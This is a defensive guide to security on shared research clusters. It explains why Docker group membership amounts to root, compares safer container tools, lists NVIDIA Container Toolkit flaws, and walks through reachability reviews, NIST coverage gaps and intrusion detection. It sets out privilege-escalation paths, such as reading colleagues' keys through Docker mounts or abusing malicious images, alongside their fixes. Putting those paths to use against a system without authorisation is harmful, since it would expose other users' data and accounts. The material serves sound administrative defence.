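A container shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and emulated hardware, which isolates it better but makes it less efficient, as Li, Lafuente Mercado and colleagues (2024) explain in *Syndeo*. If a program in a container exploits a flaw in the shared kernel, it may become root on the host and reach everything root can reach from there.

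Müller, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2023) compared nine container tools in *Survey of adaptive containerization architectures for HPC* and found that those built for clusters typically leave out network isolation, partly because it can interfere with HPC applications. A notebook running in such a container is therefore as exposed to other users as one running outside it.

Apptainer, a container tool common on clusters, makes the user's home directory available inside the container by default. Users can turn this off when they start a container, which is a sensible precaution with unfamiliar code.

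### Why access to Docker amounts to root

In Docker's usual setup, the `docker` command sends a request to a background service that runs as root, and the service starts the container. Linux checks only whether the user may contact the service, which usually depends on membership of the `docker` group. The service then acts with root's powers, so the user's own file permissions don't limit what it can do.

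Docker can make a host directory available inside a container, which is how researchers give a training script its dataset. But Docker doesn't check whether the user has permission to open that directory, and programs in a container run as root unless the image (the packaged files it starts from) or the user specifies otherwise. In the usual setup, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host. Setting Amina's home directory to 700 therefore doesn't keep Ben out if he belongs to the `docker` group. He could read her private keys or add his own key to the list of those allowed to log in as her, and on plain NFS he could also pose as her to the file server.

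Ben doesn't need a software flaw to do this, and he can use the same feature to change the host's system files. This is why Docker advises that only trusted users should control the service.

By default, Docker takes some powers away from root inside a container, such as loading kernel modules. This limits an intruder who breaks into a program in a container that somebody else configured, but not a user who can give Docker commands, because that user can restore those powers.

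On a laboratory server, an administrator may have added every student to the `docker` group so that they could run containers without sudo. Each of them then has the equivalent of root, without the record of commands that sudo can keep. To find out who has this access, an administrator should check:

- the members of the group, with `getent group docker`
- the permissions on the service's socket, usually `/var/run/docker.sock`
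- any container that has this socket inside it, since a program there can also command the service
- whether the service accepts requests over the network

Docker warns that even behind a firewall, containers on the same machine may still reach the Docker service, so network connections to it should require certificates. Removing someone from the `docker` group doesn't close sessions they already have open, so the administrator should end those.

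Docker also works poorly with Slurm. Its root service starts the container outside the user's job, so Slurm's memory and GPU limits don't apply to the container.

### Safer ways to start a container

The alternatives mostly depend on user namespaces, which let a process be root inside a container while remaining an ordinary user outside it. The kernel does this by translating user IDs. In an example from Apptainer's *User Namespaces & Fakeroot*, a user has ID 1000 on the host and an extra range of IDs starting at 100000. Root in her container, ID 0, maps to 1000 on the host, ID 1 maps to 100000, ID 2 maps to 100001, and so on.

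She can therefore install packages as root in the container, and the files she creates belong to her on the host. If she tries to open a colleague's private file, the kernel checks the permissions of user 1000 and denies access.

The extra ranges must not overlap with one another or with any real user's ID, because a program in one person's container could then act as somebody else. An administrator who removes a user's range should not give it to another person, who could open any files the first user left behind. Apptainer can instead disable a range and keep it reserved.

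| Arrangement | Who is root, and where | What a kernel flaw would mean | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Docker | The service is root on the host, and so is root in the container | Little extra risk from Docker users, who already have the equivalent of root | Slurm's limits and protection from one another |
| Docker with remapped users | The service is root on the host; root in the container is an ordinary user outside | A program in the container could become root on the host | Easy access to their own files from the container |
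| Rootless Docker | The user is root only inside the container | The same, with more kernel code open to ordinary users | Some speed and network features; image storage on NFS |
| Apptainer without a root helper | The user is herself, or root only inside the container | The same as for rootless Docker | Some speed, private networks and full use of project groups |
| Enroot with Pyxis | The user is herself, or root only inside the container | The same as for rootless Docker | Private networks and built-in support for GPUs from other makers |

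#### Docker without host root

Docker has been able to remap root in its containers to an unprivileged user on the host since version 1.10, but the option is off by default. Remapping limits the damage from a malicious image. However, the Docker daemon still runs as root, and a user who can send it commands can start a container without remapping. Staff therefore can't safely give students access to the daemon.

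In rootless mode, each user runs a separate Docker service under their own account instead of sharing one that runs as root. This is probably the easiest change for a laboratory whose students already know Docker, since most commands stay the same. The administrator must also remove users from the old `docker` group, or they can keep using the root service.

Rootless Docker is less convenient on a cluster. A user needs her own service on every node where she runs containers, which Müller and colleagues consider wasteful because each service usually controls a single container. Docker's image store also has to be on a local disk if home directories are on NFS.

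#### Apptainer

Apptainer needs no permanent service. It runs a container as an ordinary process under the user's account, so the usual file permissions apply. It can also convert Docker images, so researchers can keep using most published images. Müller and colleagues note that some images need changes because they expect several user IDs or a private network.

According to Apptainer's security guide, programs in an Apptainer container can still access the files of all the user's groups but can't switch to another default group. New files in a shared project directory may therefore end up in the wrong group.

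Large Python environments can also load slowly when Apptainer runs without a root helper, because it then reads the packed image through an ordinary program instead of the kernel's driver. Müller and colleagues cite benchmarks in which this cut the rate of random reads by about a factor of ten. Compiled programs are slowed mostly at startup, but Python can be slowed more because it may open thousands of small files. Unpacking the image onto the node's own disk avoids most of the slowdown.

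#### Enroot and Pyxis

NVIDIA's Enroot unpacks an image into a directory and runs it entirely as the user who started it. Pyxis, a Slurm plugin, lets users name an image when they submit a job and then starts Enroot inside that job, so Slurm's limits on the job also apply to the container. Slurm loads Pyxis into the helper process that starts each job. That process runs as root, so only administrators should be able to change the plugin.

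Enroot's small developer base is a risk for sites that depend on it. Müller and colleagues counted 9 contributors, compared with 148 for Apptainer, and warned that administrators might have to take over maintenance if a company changed its plans. Those counts are from 2023, though, and NVIDIA has a commercial reason to keep Enroot working on its GPUs.

### Singularity and the dispute over root helpers

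Apptainer began as Singularity, which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed for shared clusters. Singularity's developers, quoted by Li and colleagues, called Docker's root service a "fatal design flaw" for such systems. Singularity had no such service, but it had a setuid helper, a program that runs as root no matter who starts it. The helper set up the container and then continued with the user's privileges.

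Singularity proved unsafe at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre. Brayford, Vallecorsa and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying AI Frameworks on Secure HPC Systems with Containers*, report that users of a test system there escalated their privileges and the centre had to take the system out of service. Leibniz then banned Singularity from all its machines.

Brayford and colleagues don't identify the flaw or the version of Singularity, so readers can't tell whether an update would have been enough. But one of the dangers they list comes from Singularity's design, which let an ordinary user give the kernel arbitrary data to read as a file system. Linux's file system drivers are not built to withstand a deliberately malformed disk image, so a user who supplies one may be able to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

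The centre chose Charliecloud instead, a tool of about 800 lines of code that relied on user namespaces and needed no root helper. Researchers built an image on a computer where they had root, then copied it to SuperMUC-NG as an archive. They had to install every package before copying the image because the supercomputer had no direct internet connection.

A flaw disclosed in 2023 supported the centre's concern about disk images. SUSE's *CVE-2023-30549* describes a fault in the kernel's code for ext4, a common Linux file system. On older systems without the kernel fix, a user could reach the fault through Apptainer's setuid helper. Apptainer 1.1.8 turned off ext4 mounts by default when the helper was in use.

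#### What has changed since 2019

The open-source Singularity project joined the Linux Foundation in 2021 and became Apptainer. The company Sylabs develops a separate version, SingularityCE. Apptainer 1.0 used the setuid helper by default, but standard installations since version 1.1 leave it out. SingularityCE still uses it by default, so an administrator who finds a `singularity` command on a cluster should check which program it is and how it starts containers.

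Sylabs' *Security in SingularityCE* gives reasons for keeping the setuid helper. Many HPC sites don't let ordinary users create user namespaces, group permissions work better without them, and the kernel can mount images faster. Some sites also believe that a flaw in the kernel's user namespace code could do more damage than a flaw in one setuid program.

The record of disclosed flaws gives that last argument some support. Apptainer's own guide acknowledges that researchers have announced more flaws exploitable through kernel namespaces than flaws in Apptainer and Singularity, and attributes this to the much closer scrutiny the kernel receives. That is plausible, but administrators still have to install each kernel fix urgently and restart the machines.

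The Apptainer project suggests a way to reduce this risk. Nearly all the recent kernel exploits that began with a user namespace also needed a network namespace, which Apptainer doesn't normally use. An administrator can turn network namespaces off with this setting:

`user.max_net_namespaces = 0`

The setting also applies to programs run by root, so Docker and Podman, a similar tool, have to use the host's network, and some system services need changes. This causes little trouble on a compute node that runs only Slurm jobs, but it would cause more on a server where a laboratory runs several web services in Docker.

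Apptainer without the helper and with network namespaces off is the better choice for a cluster that updates its kernels promptly. A site that can't restart its nodes for months has a stronger reason to keep the helper and block user namespaces. Installing the helper while leaving user namespaces open to everyone exposes the site to flaws in both.

Letting all users create user namespaces also weakens rules about which containers they may run. An administrator can configure Apptainer to reject certain images, but users can compile their own copy without the restriction. Ubuntu 24.04 and later allow user namespaces only for programs that an administrator has installed and approved. Apptainer works there when installed from a suitable system package. If users want to install it themselves, the administrator has to lift the restriction for the whole machine, so providing the package is usually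 better.

### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container that uses a GPU needs the host's device files and driver libraries, which the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds when the container starts. With ordinary Docker, the toolkit does this as root while also handling files from the image, so a malicious image may be able to make it perform actions on the host. The attacker doesn't have to run the image, since a researcher might download and run it from a public site where it is advertised as containing a useful model.

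| Flaw | Affected toolkit versions | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1, in the default configuration | An image gains access to the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2024-0134 | Before 1.17.0 | Links created at start-up lead outside the container | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Up to 1.17.3 | An image gets around the first fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 (with CDI, only before 1.17.5) | An attacker runs code with higher privileges | 1.17.8 |
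| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | An attacker runs code and gains higher privileges | 1.19.1 |

In CVE-2024-0132, an attacker could change a file after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail* (2024), which relays NVIDIA's description, the flaw does not affect systems that use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to list in advance which devices and files a container should receive.

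TechRadar's *Nvidia systems could be facing another worrying security flaw* reported that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a way around the first fix, and this bypass became CVE-2025-23359. NVIDIA responded in version 1.17.4 by no longer letting containers use their own CUDA compatibility libraries by default. These libraries let software written for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, run with an older driver.

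Version 1.17.5 restored that feature through a hook, a small program that runs as the container starts, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The same hook was later involved in CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let an attacker run code with elevated permissions, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266*. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a public copy of NVIDIA's record, also lists CDI as affected in versions before 1.17.5, so a site that had relied on CDI to avoid the earlier flaws was still exposed if its toolkit was older than 1.17.5.

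Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical" because an attacker needs local access with low privileges. That requirement offers less protection on a research cluster, where every user has such access and can often choose the image. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, along with a related one that could let an image tamper with data.

The latest flaw, CVE-2026-24260, is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates it to 1 July and gives it a severity of 8.5 out of 10. The published description does not exempt CDI, so sites should update whichever mode they use. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* found no reports of exploitation by 13 November and listed no fixed version, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* confirms that version 1.19.1 contains the fix.

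NVIDIA made the Container Device Interface (CDI) the default in version 1.18.0 of its Container Toolkit and now discourages the older mode. Until version 1.18.2, a container that asked for no GPUs could receive all of them, although Slurm's device limits would still have applied to a container running inside a job.

These flaws may also affect clusters without Docker. According to NVIDIA's notes, Enroot under Slurm calls one of the toolkit's programs directly. Enroot runs that program as the user, so a malicious image would probably gain only that user's permissions unless it also exploited something else. Apptainer's usual GPU option finds the driver files without the toolkit, but another option uses it. Staff should run `nvidia-ctk --version` on every GPU node to check the installed version. Sites with Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, may get the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU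 Operator, which needs its own update.

### How DHinfra.at divides the work

DHinfra.at, a small Austrian cluster for digital humanities that Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues describe, combines several of these arrangements. Users run containers through Enroot and Pyxis. Staff keep ready-made CUDA and PyTorch images on shared storage, and users can add their own Python packages and save the result. The saved images need to be rebuilt periodically because host updates don't update the libraries inside them.

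A job submitted from the command line runs directly on the host unless it names an image. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues consider this acceptable on a "semi-trusted research cluster". Forcing every job into an Enroot container would add only limited protection, because the container has its user's permissions and she could still read a file that a colleague had left readable to others. With or without containers, the cluster has to separate users through file permissions, hidden processes and device limits.

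A container can still protect a user from her own software if it excludes her home directory. JupyterHub, the cluster's notebook service, always starts a session in a container, which gives people who rarely use Linux a working environment. Whether the container also protects their keys depends on which directories staff mount in it.

For work that needs stronger isolation or a long-lived environment, DHinfra.at offers virtual machines and LXC containers over a VPN. LXC containers share the host's kernel, so protection against kernel flaws requires a virtual machine. A virtual machine whose users have root should not mount home directories over plain NFS. Giving a virtual machine its own GPU takes that GPU out of the common pool, which matters on a cluster with only a few dozen GPUs.

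DHinfra.at's language models still run through Docker's root service. NVIDIA's toolkit flaws are most dangerous there because a malicious model-serving image could attack the host through a root process. Staff should therefore choose those images themselves, pin the exact version and test updates before deployment. The cluster's web services also run in Docker, on its head node, so ordinary users need to stay out of the `docker` group on that machine too.

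Many researchers never need to run code on the cluster. They use an access key to send text to a language model over the web, and this web interface has become DHinfra.at's most used. An intruder who steals such a key can query the models the key permits and use up the project's allowance, but doesn't get a Linux account from which to attack the kernel or read other people's files.

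## Testing how far one compromised account can reach

A student's account with no special permissions can still lead to root if the student can read a colleague's private key and that colleague belongs to the `docker` group. An administrator who checks key files and Docker separately might call each problem minor. In a reachability review, reviewers look for such chains by starting from an ordinary account and working out every other account, machine and data store an intruder could reach.

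### Permission and limits

Whoever is responsible for the system should approve the review in writing. At a university, that may be the head of department rather than the doctoral student who runs the server. The approval should name the reviewers, the machines, the dates and someone to call if a service fails.

The test should also exclude other institutions' systems. A key in a user's home directory may open another centre's cluster, but trying it there would be an intrusion. The reviewers should ask the key's owner which systems it opens and have them replace it.

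Reviewers can usually test how far an account can reach without reading a colleague's files. Staff can create two test accounts through the usual process for new students, so that both get the default groups and permissions. They then put a marker file and a credential that grants no access in the second account, and a reviewer logged in to the first tries to reach them. For real users' sensitive files, reviewers can record the path, owner and permissions without opening the files.

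### Listing and following the links

The review starts by listing accounts, machines, data stores and credentials. The accounts should include shared logins, service accounts and those of people who have left. The data stores should include backups and scratch space, and the credentials should include Slurm's shared key and any key that a backup job uses. The file server's list of permitted clients is a better source for the machines than the department's inventory, which may omit old, forgotten workstations. The Stakkato intruder often became root on such machines.

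The reviewers then record which item gives access to which, with one row for each link. In this example, Ben is a user who has left his key readable:

| From | To | Why the link exists | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | Ben's account | Everyone can read Ben's private key | Permissions on the file and every directory above it |
| Ben's account | Root on each server | Ben belongs to the `docker` group | Group members on each server |
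| Root on any server | Every home directory | The servers use plain NFS | The `sec=` setting on each export |

To follow the links, the reviewers write down the test account, add everything it can reach, then add everything those items can reach, and continue until a pass adds nothing new. A spreadsheet is enough for forty users, and a short script can handle thousands. Some links work only at certain times. For example, root can misuse a forwarded SSH agent only while the user who forwarded it is connected. The reviewers should count these links as open, because an intruder can wait until they work.

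Next, the reviewers close a link and test again. Ben has to make the file private and also replace his key, because someone may already have copied it. The reviewers then repeat the attempt from the same test account, check that ordinary jobs and data transfers still work, and follow the remaining links in case another path leads to the same place.

### Configuration review and live tests

A live test shows only what one account can do on the day of the test. A new test account belongs to no research project, so testing with it won't reveal that ten members of a project can alter each other's Python packages. It also won't reveal a sudo rule that applies to one professor, or a key that survives only in an old backup. Reading the configuration can find all of these. It is also the safer way to look for kernel flaws, since exploiting one could crash a server running other people's jobs.

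The configuration shows what administrators intended, but the machines may be doing something else. San Diego's staff had installed a kernel patch in 2004, but one workstation was still running the old kernel. In 2025, a Slurm upgrade broke the module that ties SSH sessions to jobs. Trying to log in to a node without a job might have revealed that fault, which a review of the settings would have missed. Live tests can also expose settings that are safe separately but unsafe together. RIKEN now attributes the Fugaku intrusion to such a combination.

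Staff can't run every test on every node of a large cluster. In the May 2025 draft of NIST's security overlay for clusters, Guo and colleagues suggest that scanning one node may be enough if the nodes are identical, or one copy of the system image if the nodes have no disks. This saves a lot of time, but staff should first confirm that the nodes are identical. They should also test each type of machine, since San Diego's intruder came back through a type staff had not fixed.

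### A worked example with forty users

Suppose forty users share four servers, with home directories on NFS. Six users have each left a reusable login credential in a file that everyone can read. Three users can run Docker as root, and only one of them, Ben, is also among the six.

The sums below depend on these assumptions:

- The intruder starts with one account, and all forty are equally likely.
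- An account's reach includes the account itself.
- Each exposed credential logs in as its owner, with no passphrase or second factor.
- Root on any server can reach all forty accounts, because the servers use plain NFS.
- There are no other links between accounts.

With both problems present, an intruder who compromises any account can log in as Ben with his exposed credential, use Docker to become root, and reach every other account.

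If the administrator removes root-run Docker, an intruder can still use the six exposed credentials. They reach 6 accounts if they start from one of those six, or 7, including the starting account, if they start from any of the other 34. If the administrator instead restricts access to the readable files and replaces the credentials, an intruder who starts from one of the three Docker accounts still reaches all 40, while one who starts from any other account reaches only that account.

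| Fix | Sum | Mean reach | Largest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (40 × 40) / 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Remove root-run Docker | (6 × 6 + 34 × 7) / 40 = 274 / 40 | 6.85 | 7 |
| Close the readable files | (3 × 40 + 37 × 1) / 40 = 157 / 40 | 3.925 | 40 |
| Both | (40 × 1) / 40 | 1 | 1 |

Closing the files gives the lower mean, but it leaves a 3 in 40 chance (7.5 per cent) that the intruder's first account gives access to everything. If the intruder has five random accounts, perhaps from a phishing campaign, the chance that at least one belongs to a Docker user rises to about 34 per cent. If Docker is removed, the same intruder could reach at most 11 accounts. A laboratory that fears losing everything should therefore remove root-run Docker first if it can't do both at once.

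The quickest improvement is to deal with Ben, because he connects the two problems. If he replaces his exposed credential and nothing else changes, the mean falls from 40 to 8.425:

(3 × 40 + 5 × 5 + 32 × 6) / 40 = 337 / 40

Removing Ben from the `docker` group instead lowers the mean to 8.5. Either change takes minutes. If an administrator dealt with the other five credentials but left Ben's, the mean would still be 40.

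The result is only as accurate as the list of links. Suppose that, after both fixes, ten users turn out to share a Python environment that all of them can alter. An intruder with one of those accounts could reach all ten once the others had run the altered code. The true mean would be (10 × 10 + 30 × 1) / 40, or 3.25, rather than 1. A new kernel flaw that gave any user root would raise the mean back to 40.

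The mean also gives every account equal weight, though one may hold only coursework and another a token that can delete the laboratory's cloud storage. It helps to list the few most valuable accounts and count separately how many starting points lead to each.

### Checking coverage against NIST's guidance

Two NIST publications on cluster security can help reviewers find gaps in their lists. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes the threats to each of a cluster's four zones. It is meant as a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. The other publication is the overlay, SP 800-234, which Guo, Licata and colleagues published in final form in May 2026.

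The 2025 draft of the overlay lists 288 controls. One limits how many sessions a user can have open, and the other 287 come from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm. The draft tailors 60 controls by adding guidance or discussion, sometimes for only one zone. The final version also tailors 60, but sites should check the draft's details against it.

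The draft's rules for access to each zone are easy to turn into tests:

| Zone | Who should have access, in the draft | What to try from an ordinary test account |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All authorised users and administrators | List another user's processes; connect to a notebook that the second test account has opened |
| Computing | Administrators, and users on nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them | Log in to a node without a job there |
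| Storage | Only administrators log in; users open files through the mounted file system | Open the second account's marker file; log in to the storage server |
| Management | Only administrators, by a route that users' connections don't share | Connect from a login node and from a compute node |

Reviewers should also try to connect to the management zone from each public web server, since the Fugaku intruder got in through a status page. The 2024 guide warns against letting outside machines mount the file system, so reviewers should try to mount it from an unapproved test machine.

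Several of the tailored controls concern lateral movement. The draft calls for a second factor when users enter the cluster and when they change identity, for example by switching to a role account, but not when they move between nodes under the same identity. This is reasonable for people who run jobs on dozens of nodes, but the second factor won't slow an intruder who has taken over an open session and stays under that identity. The draft also calls for clearing GPUs before they pass to another user, and for isolating users to limit the harm from bad code.

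#### What compliance leaves untested

A site can follow the overlay without anyone trying to get from one account to another. NIST SP 800-53B, which defines the baselines, requires penetration testing only in the high baseline and doesn't include red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real attacker, in any of them. The moderate baseline does include independent assessments and vulnerability scans, but neither has to follow a chain of links from one account to another.

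An assessment of the forty-user laboratory could miss the larger problem. The moderate baseline includes a control against ordinary users running privileged functions, and the three Docker users' access violates it. To spot this, an assessor would have to know that membership of the `docker` group amounts to root, which is a good reason to follow the draft's advice and use assessors who know clusters. Even then, the assessor might record Docker and the readable files as separate findings without noticing that together they give an attacker access to every account.

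The baselines also don't address insiders or advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers who stay in a system for a long time. NIST expects organisations facing either threat to add controls. An intruder with a stolen login has the same access as an insider, so this gap affects almost every research cluster. The draft's list also omits the control that restricts shared accounts, and its software integrity control covers only system software, not the environments users install for their projects.

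A cluster that serves separate groups may need more than the overlay. The draft gives multi-tenant systems as an example of those that may need their own overlay, and many campus clusters are multi-tenant.

Other checklists have similar gaps. In *Network Segmentation of Users on Multi-User Servers and Networks*, Cox (2021) found that cluster security rarely covers network connections between users, so users can attack each other's programs that listen on ports. He built a tool to separate users' traffic and describes it as easy to install. Canonical's *Security hardening guidelines*, for a packaged Slurm cluster, recommend SSH keys, strong encryption, blocking repeated login attempts and restricting access by IP address. These measures help keep intruders out but do little to confine one who has logged in.

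The TOSS 4 STIG is a closer fit. Three US national laboratories developed this configuration standard with the Defense Information Systems Agency specifically for clusters, whereas most of the agency's other standards are for desktops and ordinary servers.

A site that chooses to leave a link open should record the reason, who accepted the risk and a date to reconsider. NIST expects similar records when an organisation drops a control from its baseline. The draft overlay calls for a review of unnecessary functions at least once a year and suggests quarterly reviews for the access and management zones. The same schedule would also suit the reachability review, with a few quick live tests after every upgrade.

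### What to fix first

The best order depends on who runs the system and what an intruder would want from it. The effort ratings below are rough estimates for a site that has none of these measures.

| Setting | Fix, in order | Effort | Lost convenience | Route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory server | 1. Close home directories and replace exposed credentials | Hours | Members share through project groups | One user's account to another's |
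| | 2. Replace root-run Docker with a rootless tool | Days | Some images and scripts need changes | User account to root |
| | 3. Give everyone a personal account with an end date | Days, then a check each term | Newcomers wait for an account | Shared logins and former members |
| | 4. Remove shared home directories from machines where students have root | Days | Users copy data by hand | Root on one machine to everyone's files |
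| Campus or national cluster | 1. Close home directories at the top level | Days | Staff handle some sharing requests | One user's account to another's |
| | 2. Hide processes, and limit node logins and GPUs to each job's owner | Days, plus tests after upgrades | Some monitoring tools need exemptions | Secrets on command lines; nodes where the intruder has no job |
| | 3. Block connections from public web servers to the management zone | Weeks | Almost none | Public service to root |
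| | 4. Require a second factor for key logins too | Months | Extra codes; exemptions for scripts | Stolen credentials from other sites |
| Company research cluster | 1. Reserve nodes for one user at a time on projects with unreleased weights | Hours | Idle GPUs | Another user's job on the same node |
| | 2. Move those weights to storage that few machines can mount | Weeks | Jobs must run on approved nodes | Root on an ordinary node to the weights |
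| | 3. Replace stored cloud keys with temporary ones for each job | Months | Long jobs need renewal | Cluster account to the company's cloud |
| | 4. Give unattended coding agents their own accounts | Weeks | Users must grant each agent access to data | Hijacked agent to its user's files |

In a laboratory, one doctoral student probably has to do all of this between experiments, so the measures that take an afternoon come first. NIST assumes that an organisation has the staff and infrastructure to carry out its baselines, but acknowledges that small organisations may not. Completing four fixes will protect a laboratory better than having a list of 288 controls that nobody has time to implement.

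A campus or national cluster should start planning for the second factor now, even though it is last in the list, because exemptions and user support take months to arrange. The second factor may also be the most valuable of the four, since most of the recorded intrusions began with stolen logins. A centre with a public dashboard should check this week what that server can connect to.

Companies can justify more effort and pay for the red-team exercises that NIST's baselines leave out. A tester should start with an ordinary researcher's account and try to reach a marker file stored beside the weights, rather than the weights.

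#### Costs and researchers' objections

Published figures, such as those for the Spectre and Meltdown patches and for encrypted NFS, cover speed better than staff time. Prout and colleagues don't report how much money or staff time Lincoln Laboratory's separation measures required, although the laboratory has worked on them for more than two decades. A small department can't infer from their paper how long copying the whole design would take.

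Guo and colleagues write that users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow the system or get in the way of research. They recommend measuring the slowdown before deciding whether it is acceptable. An administrator could time a few of the site's own training jobs with and without a security measure and publish the results. Closing home directories, hiding processes and replacing exposed keys should not measurably slow a training run, so researchers have little reason to oppose these measures over speed.

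Objections about interrupted work are often stronger. According to the overlay's draft, logging out idle users can end an interactive job and make its owner lose their place in the queue, so sites often never ask users to log in again during a session. As a compromise, users can run their work in a tool such as tmux, which keeps a program running after its login session ends. The centre can then close idle sessions without losing anyone's results.

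Some restrictions move work to other computers. Lincoln Laboratory doesn't let users build Singularity containers on its systems, so they have to build them on a computer where they have administrator rights. That may be difficult for a student with a university-managed laptop. The laboratory prefers shared software installations for most purposes, partly because old containers accumulate in users' directories and people forget what they were for.

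Security measures that each user must choose to use have rarely been widely adopted. Prout and colleagues report that few have adopted attempts to add encryption and authentication to MPI. Products that divide a cluster into fixed security levels have also had little success, and Seagate no longer sells one such storage system. These products suited sites with a few well-defined projects but not those with thousands of users and groups. Controls that are on by default and that most users never notice usually work better.

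## Detecting an intrusion, containing it and restoring service

A cluster with all of these controls can still let in an intruder with a stolen login, because it can't distinguish the intruder from the login's owner. Adamson tells Oak Ridge's users that every event on a system, from reading a file to running a job, should have an identifiable person who intended it. Logs show which account did something but not whether its owner intended it, so staff often have to ask her. They should phone or visit, since an intruder may be reading her email. If she uses a coding agent, she may not be able to answer.

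### Signs worth collecting

| Sign | Common innocent cause | What it can miss | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar network | Travel, a VPN or a new internet provider | An intruder who connects through the user's own university | Ask the user |
| One address using several accounts | A portal, a jump host or a classroom | An intruder with a different address for each account | See whether the accounts have a new key in common |
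| New accepted key | A new laptop | Use of a key already on the list | Compare its fingerprint with the owner's |
| Altered SSH program | A software update | Password theft from the running program | Compare the file with the distributor's copy, using a clean machine |
| Unexplained root activity | Maintenance or backups | Processes that the intruder has hidden | Match it to a named administrator and task |
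| Steady, heavy computation | A simulation or training run | Mining in quiet hours; theft of files | Find out what the program is and where it connects |

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) includes a search for any address that failed to log in under five or more usernames. This finds people guessing passwords but misses an intruder with working keys, so staff should run the same search on successful logins, excluding the site's own portals and jump hosts. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) includes a search that tracks an SSH key by its fingerprint. If one key opens several people's accounts, an intruder may well have added it.

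*Hopper* (2021), a system for detecting lateral movement, links separate logins into paths and looks for a change of username along the way. On a cluster, a login to Amina's account from Ben's session is suspicious enough to justify a phone call. But forty people may be on the login node at once, and the destination's log shows only that the login came from that node. To find out who started it, staff need the login node's own record of which user ran the SSH program.

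With process accounting turned on, Linux logs every program that each user starts. Ermopoulos and Yurcik's *NVision-PA* presents a tool for summarising these records and cites earlier work that used them to catch intruders posing as legitimate cluster users. The records normally include a program's name but not its full command line, so they don't expose passwords typed there, but they also don't show where SSH connected.

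File dates are poor evidence. The Kobalos malware could change the dates on the SSH programs it replaced, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Kobalos* (2021). File fingerprints can also miss an intruder's files. During the 2020 response, Bath received fingerprints of two of the intruders' files, with a warning that copies compiled on other machines might not match. Davenport told his team to ignore the fingerprints and look for the file itself, because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a program called `.fonts` that runs as root no matter who starts it.

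An SSH connection begins with a greeting that identifies the protocol, but Kobalos did not exchange one. Help Net Security relays ESET's advice to look for non-SSH traffic on the SSH port. A separate network sensor can do this even if the intruder controls the entire server.

#### When heavy use means mining

*Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024) describes a cryptocurrency miner that used all of a university laboratory server's processor time for about two days. The miner had the same name as a kernel process that manages memory, so Pooyan first changed the memory settings. The username was a better clue, because the miner ran under a test account and the real process runs as root.

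High load was also the first sign in a case described in CERN's *Incident Report* (2024). A site asked CERN's security team to examine a compute node, and the team found a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's files and processes. Some of the intruders' cryptocurrency mining ran only when nobody was logged in. They were also recording passwords from the running SSH server, and checking the server's program file would not have revealed this.

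There is little measured evidence on how well automatic detection works on clusters. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) tested whether programs at NERSC could be identified from a rack's power draw. It used two standard benchmark suites and varied the number of other jobs on the rack. With other jobs running, the results came close to a theoretical upper limit, but that limit can itself be low if the other jobs mask the program's power signal. The tests also used known programs, so they don't give a detection rate for intruders.

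False alarms are a problem even for an accurate detector, because intrusions are rare. Suppose 2 of a cluster's 10,000 weekly jobs are cryptocurrency miners, and a detector finds both but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would get about 100 false alarms and two real ones. They could check each flagged job's program and network connections before contacting its owner, but they could not safely cancel every flagged job.

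Studies outside clusters have reported better results. *CryptoCatch* (2026) looks for mining in network traffic, then contacts the suspected mining server to confirm. It reports an F1 score of 0.99, a measure that combines the share of miners found with the share of alarms that were correct. Contacting the server reduced false positives to below 5 per cent, from an industry average of about 30 per cent. A cluster would have to measure its own rates, since its normal traffic is different. In the title of *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), "HPC" means hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor, rather than high-performance computing.

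### Why logs have to leave the machine

An intruder with root can erase or rewrite any log on the machine. In the CERN case, a script cleared the main system log and the login log. Entries already on another machine are safe from this, so each node should send entries as it writes them rather than in a nightly batch.

The intruder can still stop a node from sending entries or make it send false ones, so the collecting machine should raise an alarm when a node stops sending them, and investigators should trust entries from before the intruder gained root more than later ones. The collecting machine should not accept the cluster's administrator keys, because someone who steals them, as happened at Fugaku, could then delete both copies of the entries.

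The most useful records to copy are SSH logins with key fingerprints, sudo commands, process accounting and Slurm's job history. EGI, whose security team coordinated warnings in 2020, requires its member centres to be able to produce six months of successful SSH logins and three months of most other records. Six months may be barely enough, because in the CERN case, people calling themselves security researchers had reported full access to the data centre six months before the team's investigation. Keeping login records for a year would be safer, but they show where researchers travel and when they work, so few staff should be able to read them.

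### When only one account seems affected

An early judgement that the intruder has no root access can soon change, as it did at Bath, so staff should keep looking for signs of it while they take these steps:

1. Save a list of the account's processes and connections, and copies of its accepted keys, startup files and job scripts.
2. Suspend the account everywhere it works, including web portals, and revoke its certificates and tokens.
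3. End its sessions, cancel its queued and running jobs, remove its scheduled tasks and check the nodes for leftover processes.
4. Remove any key the owner doesn't recognise, and undo changes to startup files and shared programs.
5. List what the account could read, and have the owners of any exposed credentials replace them.
6. Search for logins to other accounts from the same addresses or with the same keys.

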